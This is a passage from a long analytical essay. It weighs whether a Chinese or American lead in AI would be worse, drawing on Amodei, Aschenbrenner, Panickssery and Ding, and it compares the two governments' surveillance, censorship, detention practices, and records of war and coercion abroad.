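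The number of people a ruler needs therefore matters. If each person had a 5 percent chance of refusing an order to shoot, about 5,000 of 100,000 soldiers would refuse, and others might follow their example. If ten people with the same chance of refusing could operate an army of drones, the chance that none refused would be 60 percent, and the ruler could improve the odds by choosing the ten most loyal. Amodei calls this the danger of too few "fingers on the button".

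AI could replace the enforcers who watch people, those who decide who is disloyal, and those who use force. The first two jobs mostly need software. Amodei points out that a government can already record conversations in public places, but until now it would have had trouble sorting through them all. AI could transcribe them and infer who opposes the government, even if nobody said so openly. The third job needs huge numbers of robots and drones. China has more of the industry needed to build them than any other country, but no government yet has a robot army that could replace its soldiers.

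Even then, rulers would depend on the engineers who train, repair and update the machines, and a disloyal engineer could do more damage than a disloyal policeman. They would also need to solve alignment. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police that are perfectly obedient to one leader, but a government that can't make its AI reliably obey would still have an unreliable force. People can also design machines to refuse orders. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to courts and legislatures, possibly with a judge or review panel able to switch them off, but this would offer little protection in a country where the ruling party controls the courts.

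These points weaken the premise but don't refute it. A ruler who needs a few hundred loyal experts is much safer than one who needs a million loyal soldiers. But the premise doesn't depend on who has the best AI, because a government could automate much of its surveillance with models a year or two old, especially against citizens who have no comparable AI to defend themselves. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome within China", and that a balance of power between countries would not prevent it. Much of the danger to Chinese citizens would therefore exist under an American lead too, so that danger is a poor measure of how much worse a Chinese lead would be.

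### Whether such rule could be permanent

Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could remove nearly all the threats that ended past dictatorships. It would probably work best against popular uprisings and military coups, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a ruler from dying or prevent party leaders from fighting over who gives the AI its orders. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the CCP could use AI to enforce loyalty within the party as well. That would make such a fight less likely, but whoever controlled the loyalty checks would have a good chance of taking over.

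AI could also help a dictator's opponents. In his earliest essay on the subject, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagined everyone carrying an AI more skilled than Srđa Popović, a Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević. Repressive governments survive partly because people don't know how many others share their discontent, and such an AI could tell them. But it would help only if the government couldn't block it, and Amodei thought democracies would need to have the best AI to ensure that.

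This is a better argument for an American lead than the claim about enforcers alone, because the lead matters here, but it is much more speculative. China already blocks foreign websites and apps, and nobody has shown how to deliver a powerful AI to hundreds of millions of people against their government's will.

Foreign defeat is the other main way dictatorships end. A regime could protect itself against this by becoming stronger than all its rivals, or by having enough nuclear weapons to deter them, as China does now. AI might therefore keep the CCP in power much longer even if it never ruled any other country.

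### Whether the danger would reach other countries

Aschenbrenner describes the CCP's repression in China at length, but admits that he doesn't know what it intends. He writes that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence, though he thinks the history of similar dictators is a reason not to count on that. This is the least developed part of his argument. Repression at home is some evidence of what a government would do abroad, but governments can treat their own citizens brutally without wanting to conquer the world.

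*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of Amodei, calls it strange that he wants to help build American weapons when he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of a Chinese lead. Their suffering matters whatever country they live in, so it still counts against a Chinese lead. But given his concession, the claim that one would threaten other countries needs further evidence.

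China sells surveillance technology to other autocracies, and Amodei and Anthropic argue that better AI would make it more useful to them. Ding responds by citing Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who study how countries govern the internet. Americans once expected the internet to bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran, and it did not. Yoo and Mueller think the fear that Chinese networks will make other governments authoritarian repeats that mistake. Their argument is some reason to think free countries would stay free, but a much weaker one to think Chinese technology wouldn't help governments that want to repress their people and lack the tools.

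The final premise has two parts, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about the first. Aschenbrenner would use a secure American lead to offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on its spread and rules on safety. The CCP could then continue to automate repression at home, so an American lead would not protect Chinese citizens from it. Amodei's "entente" of democracies would go further, using its superior AI to contain autocracies and prevent human rights abuses inside them. He hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top. His plan might help Chinese citizens, but it would also give Beijing a strong reason to sabotage the American effort or attack before it was too late. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy in *The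 AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it is against America's own security interests.

The second part of the argument is that the United States wouldn't behave the same way. Amodei doesn't take this for granted. He ranks democracies second, after the CCP, among the actors who might abuse AI to seize power, because AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could also get around its usual safeguards. He therefore wants legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. So the premise is partly a prediction that Americans will adopt such limits in time.

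### Three threats that people confuse

Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* collects warnings about a Chinese lead from Amodei, Aschenbrenner, Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, Senator Ted Cruz and others. It finds that they shift between three threats: China might conquer Western countries, its wealth and prestige might lead others to adopt its system, or the CCP might become impossible to overthrow.

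| Threat | What would have to be true | How much worse than a US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest of Western countries | A lead brings overwhelming power, even against nuclear weapons, and the CCP chooses to use it for conquest. AI enforcers make its rule last. | Vastly worse for people in the West. For other countries, it depends on how the United States would use the same power. |
| Spread of China's model through prestige | A lead makes China richer and its technology more attractive, and other governments copy its system. Robot police and permanent rule are not needed. | Moderately worse, especially for people whose governments want more control. Many countries could change course later. |
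| A CCP that nobody can overthrow | AI replaces most enforcers, and no other cause brings down the regime. A Chinese lead is not needed. | A disaster for many Chinese people, but not much worse than under a US lead, unless the United States would use its lead to help them. |

Panickssery thinks most people have the first threat in mind and considers it unfounded, mainly because of China's foreign policy record. But he also gives the counterargument that a European in 1895 could have dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had a tiny army and had barely left its own continent, and would soon have been proved wrong. One reader went further and said that Beijing would obviously take over the world if it had a monopoly on superintelligence and could do so easily and with little risk. This argument depends more on temptation than on national character, so it is also a reason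 to fear an American monopoly.

Panickssery describes the third threat as China becoming safe from conquest by the West, and believes that Amodei's point about enforcers leads directly to it. This conflates foreign conquest with Chinese citizens removing their own government. People can hope that citizens will remain able to do that without wanting a foreign army to do it. Amodei's argument is about citizens as much as foreign powers, so it is serious even for someone who opposes overthrowing the CCP from outside.

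Anthropic's second scenario mostly describes the spread of Chinese influence, along with more hacking and a shift in military power. Anthropic uses its strongest language about permanent repression when describing the third threat. Neither amounts to the conquest of the West, which would make the largest difference to people there.

### Ding's objections and the speed of AI research

Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, objects that Anthropic describes only two futures, one with American leadership and one with authoritarian rules for the world. The paper's own account of the competition allows for more, because it separates model quality, use at home, sales abroad and political stability, and a country could do well on one and badly on another. American models might be 18 months ahead while most developing countries used cheaper Chinese ones. The two countries might stay close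 and still agree on safety rules, or the United States might win and use the technology against its own citizens.

Ding also doubts that customers will have to choose between an all-American and an all-Chinese system. The American company Perplexity has offered its users a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. A government that buys Chinese AI doesn't necessarily get Chinese political control with it, particularly if the government can alter the model.

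Ding objects to the timeline because AGI always seems to be two years away. In January 2025, Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. By June 2026, he thought it likely if progress continued for another year or two. Over those 17 months, the middle of Amodei's range slipped by about 11 months. Ding is right that the date has slipped, but a date that was always two years away would have slipped by the full 17 months.

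Ding also disputes Anthropic's prediction that governments will deploy new military capabilities in "weeks, not years". Anthropic cites the war in Ukraine, where weapons development cycles have shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there, and he points to his evidence that electricity spread slowly.

The reader who accused Ding of ignoring rapid progress was partly right. Ding did discuss AI that builds AI, but events since have supported the reader on the speed of AI development. By June 2026, according to Amodei, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic also points to faster progress. New abilities can also spread quickly within software. With help from Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

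But Firefox's developers are experts improving a computer program. Armies and factories also have to buy equipment, retrain people and reorganise their work, so Ding's case remains much stronger for them. METR also measured only a near doubling of speed at one company, which is far short of a century of military progress in a decade. Ten years is therefore too long to assume for hacking and other work done entirely on computers, but two years looks too short for the balance of power to change completely.

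Faster AI research also complicates the argument about China. It could make a short lead decisive by letting the leader pull away, but that would also make it very hard for China to overtake the United States. A weaker effect would give China more time to catch up, but its lead would bring less power. A Chinese lead would therefore be catastrophic only if the effect were strong and China got ahead before the United States benefited from it. Aschenbrenner described one way this could happen, in which Chinese spies steal a model that can do AI research and China then improves it with less caution than the Americans. A long American slowdown that China didn't join could have the same result. For anyone who fears this outcome, the possible theft of American labs' models is a greater concern than the latest Chinese model's scores.

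## How the two governments use AI against people now

Much of the fear of a Chinese lead comes from what the CCP already does. Anthropic says AI has allowed repression in Xinjiang "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve" and that Chinese exports have helped other autocrats stifle dissent. A fair comparison covers the same questions for both governments: whom they watch, how they police and detain people, what they censor, how they treat critics abroad, and what people can do about abuses.

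The evidence on the two countries is uneven. American abuses tend to come out through lawsuits, journalists and the government's own records. Researchers who study China rely on procurement notices, leaked files, company advertising and people who have left the country, so they can miss abuses or mistake an advertised system for a working one.

### Xinjiang

About 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, live in China, mainly in the north-western region of Xinjiang. In late 2016, after several attacks that the government blamed on terrorists, the authorities there began to detain Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. They used a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to pick out some of the people they detained. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a security company in Berlin reverse-engineered the phone app that connects police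 officers to this system.

Officers enter personal details into the app, including a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car. The system also tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors electricity use. It flags behaviour it classifies as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else or leaving one's home area without police permission. Using WhatsApp or having a relative with foreign links also counts against a person. Officers receive instructions through the app to investigate, and officials use lists of suspicious people to decide whom to detain. The app also grades officials on how well they carry out their tasks.

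Little of this needs advanced AI. Most of the flags seem to come from simple rules applied to an enormous database, and people still did the questioning, arresting and guarding. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions of the system wrongly rated some people as high-risk, but that police had orders to follow it without question.

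The government called the camps vocational training centres and said that people could leave at any time, but none of the former detainees whom the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) interviewed could go home, even for a visit. OHCHR found that they had generally spent between two and 18 months inside, apparently without access to lawyers. Some had to choose their offence from a list of more than 70 crimes after months inside. A leaked list from one district, which OHCHR considers very likely authentic, gives reasons for detaining 311 people. The reasons include having too many children, wearing a beard or veil, and applying for a passport but not leaving the country.

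Estimates of the number detained range from tens of thousands to more than a million. Some researchers, working partly from local records, estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the adult minority population in certain counties went through some form of detention in 2017 and 2018. OHCHR could not confirm a total but concluded that a substantial proportion of the Uyghur and other Muslim population had been detained. It also found that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity, according to ICIJ's *UN reports China may have committed ‘crimes against humanity’ in Xinjiang camps*. The US State Department had already concluded in January 2021 that they did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*.

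According to WorldECR (2022), China replied that the UN assessment "wantonly smears and slanders China". China also says that the camps have closed, but imprisonment in Xinjiang rose at about the same time. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2024) takes this as a sign that the authorities moved people from the camps into prisons. Several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026).

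The repression in Xinjiang is strong evidence of what the CCP is willing to do, but much weaker evidence that such repression depends on a lead in AI. The worst of the repression happened years before the first large chatbots, with technology that many governments could have bought.

### Surveillance and policing

The rest of China has a milder version of the same system. Outside estimates put the number of surveillance cameras in the hundreds of millions. Ryan and colleagues write that during the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced and visited even people who had covered their faces. One town in Shanghai ordered software that raises an alarm when a crowd gathers and can pass it to the district's "City Brain", which combines data from across the area. In Hangzhou, a similar system recognised a fugitive in the street, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

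Chinese prisons also use AI. State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" by 2023, and one in Guangzhou has a face-recognition roll call that flags prisoners who look angry. Ryan and colleagues didn't check the claims in detail, and they warn that officials and companies both have reasons to exaggerate such systems. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the study, but the study concludes only that AI has so far increased existing dangers in the justice system, not that it has created new ones.

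The closest American counterpart is in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps it choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE officers also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people by their faces. The news site 404 Media reported, based on government documents, that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

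American agencies also buy phone location data from commercial brokers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get records of someone's past movements from a phone company, but agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't cover data anyone can buy.

Faulty AI harms people in both countries. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in 2020 because face-recognition software had wrongly identified him as the thief. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to stop arresting people based on such a match alone. Ryan and colleagues also mention COMPAS, a program with serious racial disparities that several American jurisdictions have used to predict who will reoffend.

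The United States imprisons a larger share of its people than China appears to. The World Prison Brief lists about 540 prisoners per 100,000 people in the United States and, based on official figures, about 120 in China. China's figures leave out people awaiting trial and those in camps, but the true rate would have to be more than four times the official one to match the US rate. ICE was also holding about 70,000 people in early 2026, a record. The two countries differ mainly in why they detain people. Most American prisoners have been convicted of or charged with ordinary crimes, and ICE detains people it says have no right to stay. The United States has nothing like China's mass detention of Uyghurs for praying, wearing a beard or knowing someone abroad.

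### Whether surveillance prevents protest

The best evidence that such technology strengthens the CCP comes from *AI-tocracy*, a paper by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make face-recognition AI.

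Police bought more of it after unrest in their prefecture, a unit of local government below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next three months. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases prevented later protests, because the most restless places also buy the most. The economists got round this by using the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder influence whether a protest breaks out in a given place, and the police can't control them. So the economists asked whether weather that favoured protest led to less of it where police already had more face recognition. In their main estimate, with everything measured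 in standard deviations, the effect of such weather on unrest was

0.92 − 0.23 × (stock of face recognition)

An average stock counts as zero, and the effect at that level was 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the effect was 0.69, a quarter smaller. It fell by half or more where police had also built up their stock of high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone made no difference. Face recognition that hospitals, schools and banks bought had no clear effect, which counts against the possibility that places with more technology simply have better government and fewer protests.

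The result is suggestive but not conclusive. The main estimate is statistically significant at the loose 10 percent level. It narrowly misses the usual 5 percent level, but meets it when the economists control for population. Police forces were not randomly assigned the technology, even though the weather is random. The data on unrest come from news reports, which China censors, although the economists argue that censors mostly leave reports of local protests alone. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

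Their figures also bear on the argument that AI could replace a dictator's human enforcers. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small step toward what Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear, and the technology involved is now about a decade old.

### Censorship

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, and the companies now use AI to moderate much of it. Software scans text, pictures and video, deletes clear violations within seconds and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, whose decisions help train the software. Tencent and Baidu sell such systems to smaller companies. Recommendation algorithms must also spread "positive energy", which in practice usually means praise for the party's policies. Chatbots are subject to separate political restrictions.

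Chinese censorship still requires people. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found employers asking for "political acumen" and an eye for online trends, usually for $420 to $840 a month. The software still misses satire and coded language. It also handles some minority languages poorly, because companies have little commercial reason to build good models for them. But a government-funded laboratory in Beijing is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. Better language models would therefore remove a limit on censorship.

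The US Constitution forbids censorship of this kind, but officials can pressure companies. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the attorney general demanded it. A month earlier, the head of the broadcasting regulator threatened television companies over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. His network, ABC, suspended his show but brought it back within a week after a public outcry. Kimmel then criticised the government on air, which no Chinese presenter could do.

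### Critics abroad and foreign critics

Human Rights Watch's *China Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026) reports that China puts pressure on Uyghurs who live abroad. The IJOP makes this easier because it tracks foreign links, so police know which families to visit. The Beijing laboratory also plans to monitor opinion in countries along the Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. There is no public evidence that a working system for this monitoring exists.

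The United States has mostly acted against foreign critics inside its own borders. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search student visa holders' social media for posts that appeared to support Hamas. That month officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article about Gaza for a student newspaper. It is unclear whether AI played any part in her case. She spent six weeks in detention before a federal judge ordered her release, and in September another judge ruled that the government's policy of targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech was unconstitutional. Washington has also punished critics overseas. In July 2025 it imposed financial sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN expert who had accused Israel of genocide.

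Ryan and colleagues distinguish the two systems by intent, arguing that AI does harm through neglect in pluralistic countries and deliberately in China. That fits Robert Williams's arrest but not the search through students' posts, which was a deliberate attempt to find people because of their opinions. The number of people affected and the chance of getting a court to intervene are better grounds for distinguishing the two systems.

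### Courts and companies that refuse

In Shanghai, an AI program called the 206 System helps prosecutors decide whether to arrest a suspect. Two academics with inside access found that it weighs more than 50 factors, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors tell defendants the recommendation, but don't fully disclose the data or the algorithm behind it. Under a related Shanghai system, prosecutors who want to be more lenient than the system recommends are asked to explain why and seek approval.

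The CCP controls the police, the prosecutors and the judges, so a Chinese defendant has no independent body to turn to. This matters more than China's conviction rate, which was 99.7 percent in 2024, with only 418 people acquitted. American federal courts also acquit fewer than 1 percent of defendants, mainly because nearly all of them plead guilty.

American courts are independent but often slow. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. A court of appeals ruled the programme illegal in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. Without the leak it might have lasted much longer.

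Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company could refuse to take part in surveillance. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and to allow any lawful use. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that requiring uses to be lawful gave too little protection, since the government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

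On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

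No Chinese AI company is known to have won even a temporary order of this kind against the army or police. But the dispute also showed that the American protection is fragile, because a government that can choose between suppliers doesn't need every company's consent. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, though it said the agreement ruled out the same uses.

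### How far the American score has fallen

Two organisations try to measure these differences. Freedom House, an American group that gets much of its money from governments, scores countries out of 100 using 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks thousands of experts about countries' elections, civil liberties, courts and legislatures. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1.

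| | United States, earlier | United States, 2026 report | China, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House (0–100) | 94 in 2010; 84 in 2025 | 81 | 9 |
| V-Dem liberal democracy index (0–1) | 0.75 in the 2025 report | 0.57 | about 0.04 |

The United States still scores far higher than China on both the V-Dem and Freedom House indexes. But its lead on V-Dem's index shrank by about a quarter in one year, and V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. Expert ratings can exaggerate a sudden change, because experts read the same alarming news as everyone else, and Freedom House recorded a much smaller fall. Neither index measures the use of AI or how a government treats people in other countries. Human Rights Watch's *China Repression Deepens Extends Abroad* (2026) criticises China at length, but also names the Trump administration as a threat to the international human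 rights system.

### Whether China exports repression

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. Some of that business grew out of repression at home. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after they won a police contract in a place with recent unrest.

But a sale doesn't prove that the technology made the buyer more repressive. ChinAI quotes Yoo and Mueller's argument against such an effect, but that argument covers only governments "that have not already embraced authoritarianism" and is about internet infrastructure, not face recognition.

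The same economists tested this more directly in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They were not more likely to buy American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese products. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline, since a government planning a crackdown might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time. Even if Yoo and Mueller are right that the wish to repress came first, the cameras could still have made the crackdown easier.

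Besides delivering equipment, Chinese suppliers may sometimes help governments spy on opponents. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials break into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied it.

Western companies sell such technology too. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries with Chinese AI surveillance technology and 32 with American. China was an important customer. The French company now called Idemia sold face recognition to Shanghai's police in 2015, and the Associated Press found in 2025 that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance system in its early years. If Chinese companies left the market, repressive governments would probably pay more and have less choice, but many could still find a supplier.

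Chinese exports therefore probably help some autocrats, but there is little evidence that they turn free countries into repressive ones. An American lead in AI models wouldn't necessarily stop the trade, because most of it involves cameras, databases and face recognition that don't need the latest models.

### From present conduct to future conduct

The difference is very large for people living under each government. China has detained a substantial part of its Uyghur population without trial, censors nearly everything its citizens can read, and gives them no independent court to appeal to. Most Americans face none of this. The difference is smaller for non-citizens in the United States, some of whom the government has watched and detained for their opinions, though in far smaller numbers. Most of the world's population lives under neither government, and how each treats its own citizens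 is a poor guide to how it would treat Kenyans or Brazilians.

Stronger AI could also change what each government can do. American restraint depends partly on judges, leakers, civil servants and companies that can refuse to cooperate, and AI could make some of them unnecessary. A government that can run its own surveillance models needs fewer analysts, so fewer people are in a position to leak its secrets as Edward Snowden did. The gap between the two countries could then narrow even if American leaders' aims got no worse.

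In China the limits have more to do with cost and with keeping the economy running. Under Mao, the government tied people to the place where they were registered. It let most of these controls lapse after 1979 because a market economy needed workers who could move, which made the controls too expensive. Human Rights Watch found that surveillance technology later let officials in Xinjiang restore a similar degree of control over selected people while most workers could still travel to their jobs. Technology had made such control affordable there, and more capable AI could make it affordable across China, whichever country built the AI first.

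## Which country is likelier to use AI for war and coercion abroad

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery doubts that China would try to conquer Western countries, mainly because he doesn't think it is aggressive. It has one acknowledged military base abroad, while the United States has more than 700. It spends 1.7 percent of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Panickssery also cites Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who thought Americans felt obliged to spread their values everywhere while China did not try to convert anyone. He adds that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border and has never secretly tried to overthrow a foreign government.

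### Checking the evidence

The count of Chinese bases is slightly out of date. Besides its base in Djibouti, China helped open a military logistics and training centre at Cambodia's Ream naval base in April 2025. Both governments deny that China can station forces there but acknowledge that Chinese personnel will help run the centre, according to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a report by the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The department thinks China has probably considered bases in about 20 other countries. China also has seven outposts in the disputed Spratly Islands, three of them with airfields and missiles. These don't appear in lists of foreign bases because Beijing regards them as its own territory.

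The number of American bases abroad depends on how a base is defined. Nicastro and Tilghman (2024), in *U.S. Overseas Basing*, a study for Congress, found at least 128 in at least 51 countries. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants to close many of them, counted about 750 separate sites in 2021. World BEYOND War, an anti-war group, counted 877 in *NO BASIS FOR THESE BASES* (2025). Even the lowest count is more than 60 times China's total, which is two if Ream counts as a Chinese base.

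The spending figures are roughly right too. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that China spent 1.7 percent of GDP on its military in 2025, while the American share fell to 3.1 percent. But a share of GDP measures the burden on the economy, and a country with a growing economy can build a much stronger military without raising that share. The United States spent $954 billion in 2025 and China about $336 billion. After inflation, Chinese spending rose by 62 percent from 2016 to 2025, and American spending by 11 percent. If both kept growing at those rates, China would catch up in about 25 years. China can also concentrate its forces near its own coast, while American forces are spread around the world.

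China still says it will never use nuclear weapons first. But it had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and is expected to have more than 1,000 by 2030, and the Department of War believes it increasingly wants them to deter other countries from joining a conventional war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that this buildup has made some people doubt the policy. The United States has far more warheads and has never promised not to use them first. Even if China keeps its promise, it could still invade a neighbour with conventional weapons.

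The historical claims are the weakest part of Panickssery's argument. A Chinese fleet captured a king in Sri Lanka in the fifteenth century, and Mao's government armed and trained communist rebels in Burma and elsewhere in South East Asia. Since Mao's death, China has mostly stopped trying to export revolution. The United States helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and invaded Iraq in 2003 partly in the name of democracy. Panickssery's contrast between the two countries is therefore much more accurate for the past 45 years than for the whole history of communist China.

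### Taiwan and China's other neighbours

Several people who replied to Panickssery objected that he focused on countries China doesn't border, when a state could conquer much of the world one neighbour at a time. China's army took control of Tibet in 1950 and 1951. It fought American-led forces in Korea from 1950 to 1953, India in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1969. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, China's allies in Cambodia, and withdrew after about a month. Panickssery's defenders reply that China has not conquered a foreign country since 1949, if Tibet counts as Chinese, and that it has settled most of its land borders through compromise. This record suggests China's aims were limited, but the invasion of Vietnam still killed tens of thousands of people.

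China's most likely war is over Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people that the CCP has never ruled. Beijing considers the island part of China, separated by a civil war that never formally ended. Some readers therefore thought Taiwan was poor evidence of how China would treat anyone else. That may be true of countries China doesn't claim, such as Brazil, but an invasion of Taiwan would be just as deadly even if Beijing called it an internal matter.

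According to the Department of War, China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That is a goal for its army, and Beijing hasn't necessarily decided to attack. The department describes four options:

- pressure short of full-scale war, including cyberattacks and limited strikes
- a larger campaign of missile and air strikes
- a blockade lasting weeks or months
- an invasion by sea and air

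Invading Taiwan would be China's most decisive option and its riskiest. China almost certainly lacks enough ships and aircraft to carry a large invasion force, and its leaders remain unsure that their army could take the island while holding off the United States. They have also removed dozens of generals for corruption.

China's pressure on Taiwan is growing. Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence zone 3,067 times in 2024, up from 1,641 in 2023. Deseret News (2026) reported that China held two days of exercises off Taiwan at the end of December 2025, days after Washington announced an arms sale to the island. USCC's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025), by the commission that advises Congress on China, describes "continued rapid preparations for the possibility of conflict". The commission and the Department of War both work for the country that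 China is preparing to fight, but Taiwan's figures also show the increase.

In the South China Sea, China uses force that stops short of war. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected its claim to historic rights over most of the sea, but China ignores the ruling. Its coast guard has rammed Philippine ships and fired water cannons at them. In June 2024 Chinese crews attacked Philippine boats with axes and spears, and a sailor lost a thumb, which surgeons later reattached. China treats Malaysia and Brunei more gently because they challenge its claims less.

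China also tries to control what people in other countries say about it. In 2018 it told foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a separate country, and many complied. In 2024 a network of fake accounts linked to its police ministry spread a faked video of the Philippine president taking drugs. AI makes such videos cheap to produce. The United States has also run secret campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts to turn Filipinos against a Chinese Covid vaccine during the pandemic.

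### A weak navy and the America of 1895

China may have avoided wars far from home simply because, until recently, it had no navy that could fight them. It also had little reason to try, because it was getting rich through trade. A peaceful government and a patient, ambitious one would both have avoided distant wars under these conditions, so we can't tell from this record which kind China has.

This is the point of Panickssery's analogy with the United States in 1895. America probably already had the world's largest economy, but it had fewer than 30,000 soldiers and no overseas empire. In 1898 it defeated Spain, took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico, and annexed Hawaii. It soon had bases in Cuba and Panama. Its war to subdue the Philippines killed perhaps 200,000 civilians, many of them through hunger and disease.

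The United States of 1895 looked harmless from Europe, but it had already taken about half of Mexico's territory and driven Native Americans off most of their land. An observer could have predicted from this that it would use force elsewhere once it had the ships. By the same reasoning, China's treatment of its neighbours is better evidence of how it would use greater power than its lack of distant wars is. That evidence is mixed. As China's navy and coast guard grew, it built airfields on disputed reefs, and after 2019 it stopped respecting the unofficial line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. Yet it has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, though it is now far stronger than nearly all its neighbours.

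China plans to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, up from three, so its behaviour far from home will soon be better evidence of its willingness to use force or coercion than it was when its navy was weak.

### Comparing the war records

People on both sides often answer this question by adding up deaths, but the total depends heavily on how they count. The estimates below cover the largest wars either country has fought since 1949. Those for the wars after 2001 come from Brown University's Costs of War project. The lower figure for each of these wars counts deaths directly from violence, and the higher one adds deaths from disease, hunger and the destruction of hospitals.

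| War | Total deaths, all sides | Who fought |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | 2.5–4 million | Both |
| Vietnam, to 1975 | 1.5–3 million | United States (China sent support troops to the other side) |
| Afghanistan, Iraq and related wars since 2001 | 0.9–4.5 million | United States |
| China's wars with India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, 1962–79 | 30,000–80,000 | China |

If we hold each country responsible for every death in the wars it fought, the American total is about 1.6 to 4 times the Chinese total. Without the Korean War, which North Korea started and both countries joined later, the American total is 30 to 250 times as large. Whether to count Korea affects the ratio more than all the uncertainty in the death estimates.

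The comparison also depends on the period chosen. If it starts in 1980, it includes only border and naval clashes for China, but all the wars the United States has fought since 2001. A recent period is more relevant to what today's governments would do, but it leaves out how either country behaves when it feels threatened on its own border, as China did in the Korean War.

Responsibility for deaths is also hard to divide. Insurgents and rival militias killed many of the people who died in Iraq, though the American invasion created the conditions for that violence. If the United States is responsible for only a quarter of the deaths in Vietnam and in the wars since 2001, and China is responsible for every death in its border wars, the American total is still 7.5 times as large. This comparison uses the lowest estimates for the American wars and the highest for the Chinese ones. Counting support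 for other people's wars would add to both records. China was the main foreign backer of the Khmer Rouge, who caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million Cambodians, while the United States helped Guatemala's army in a civil war that killed about 200,000 people.

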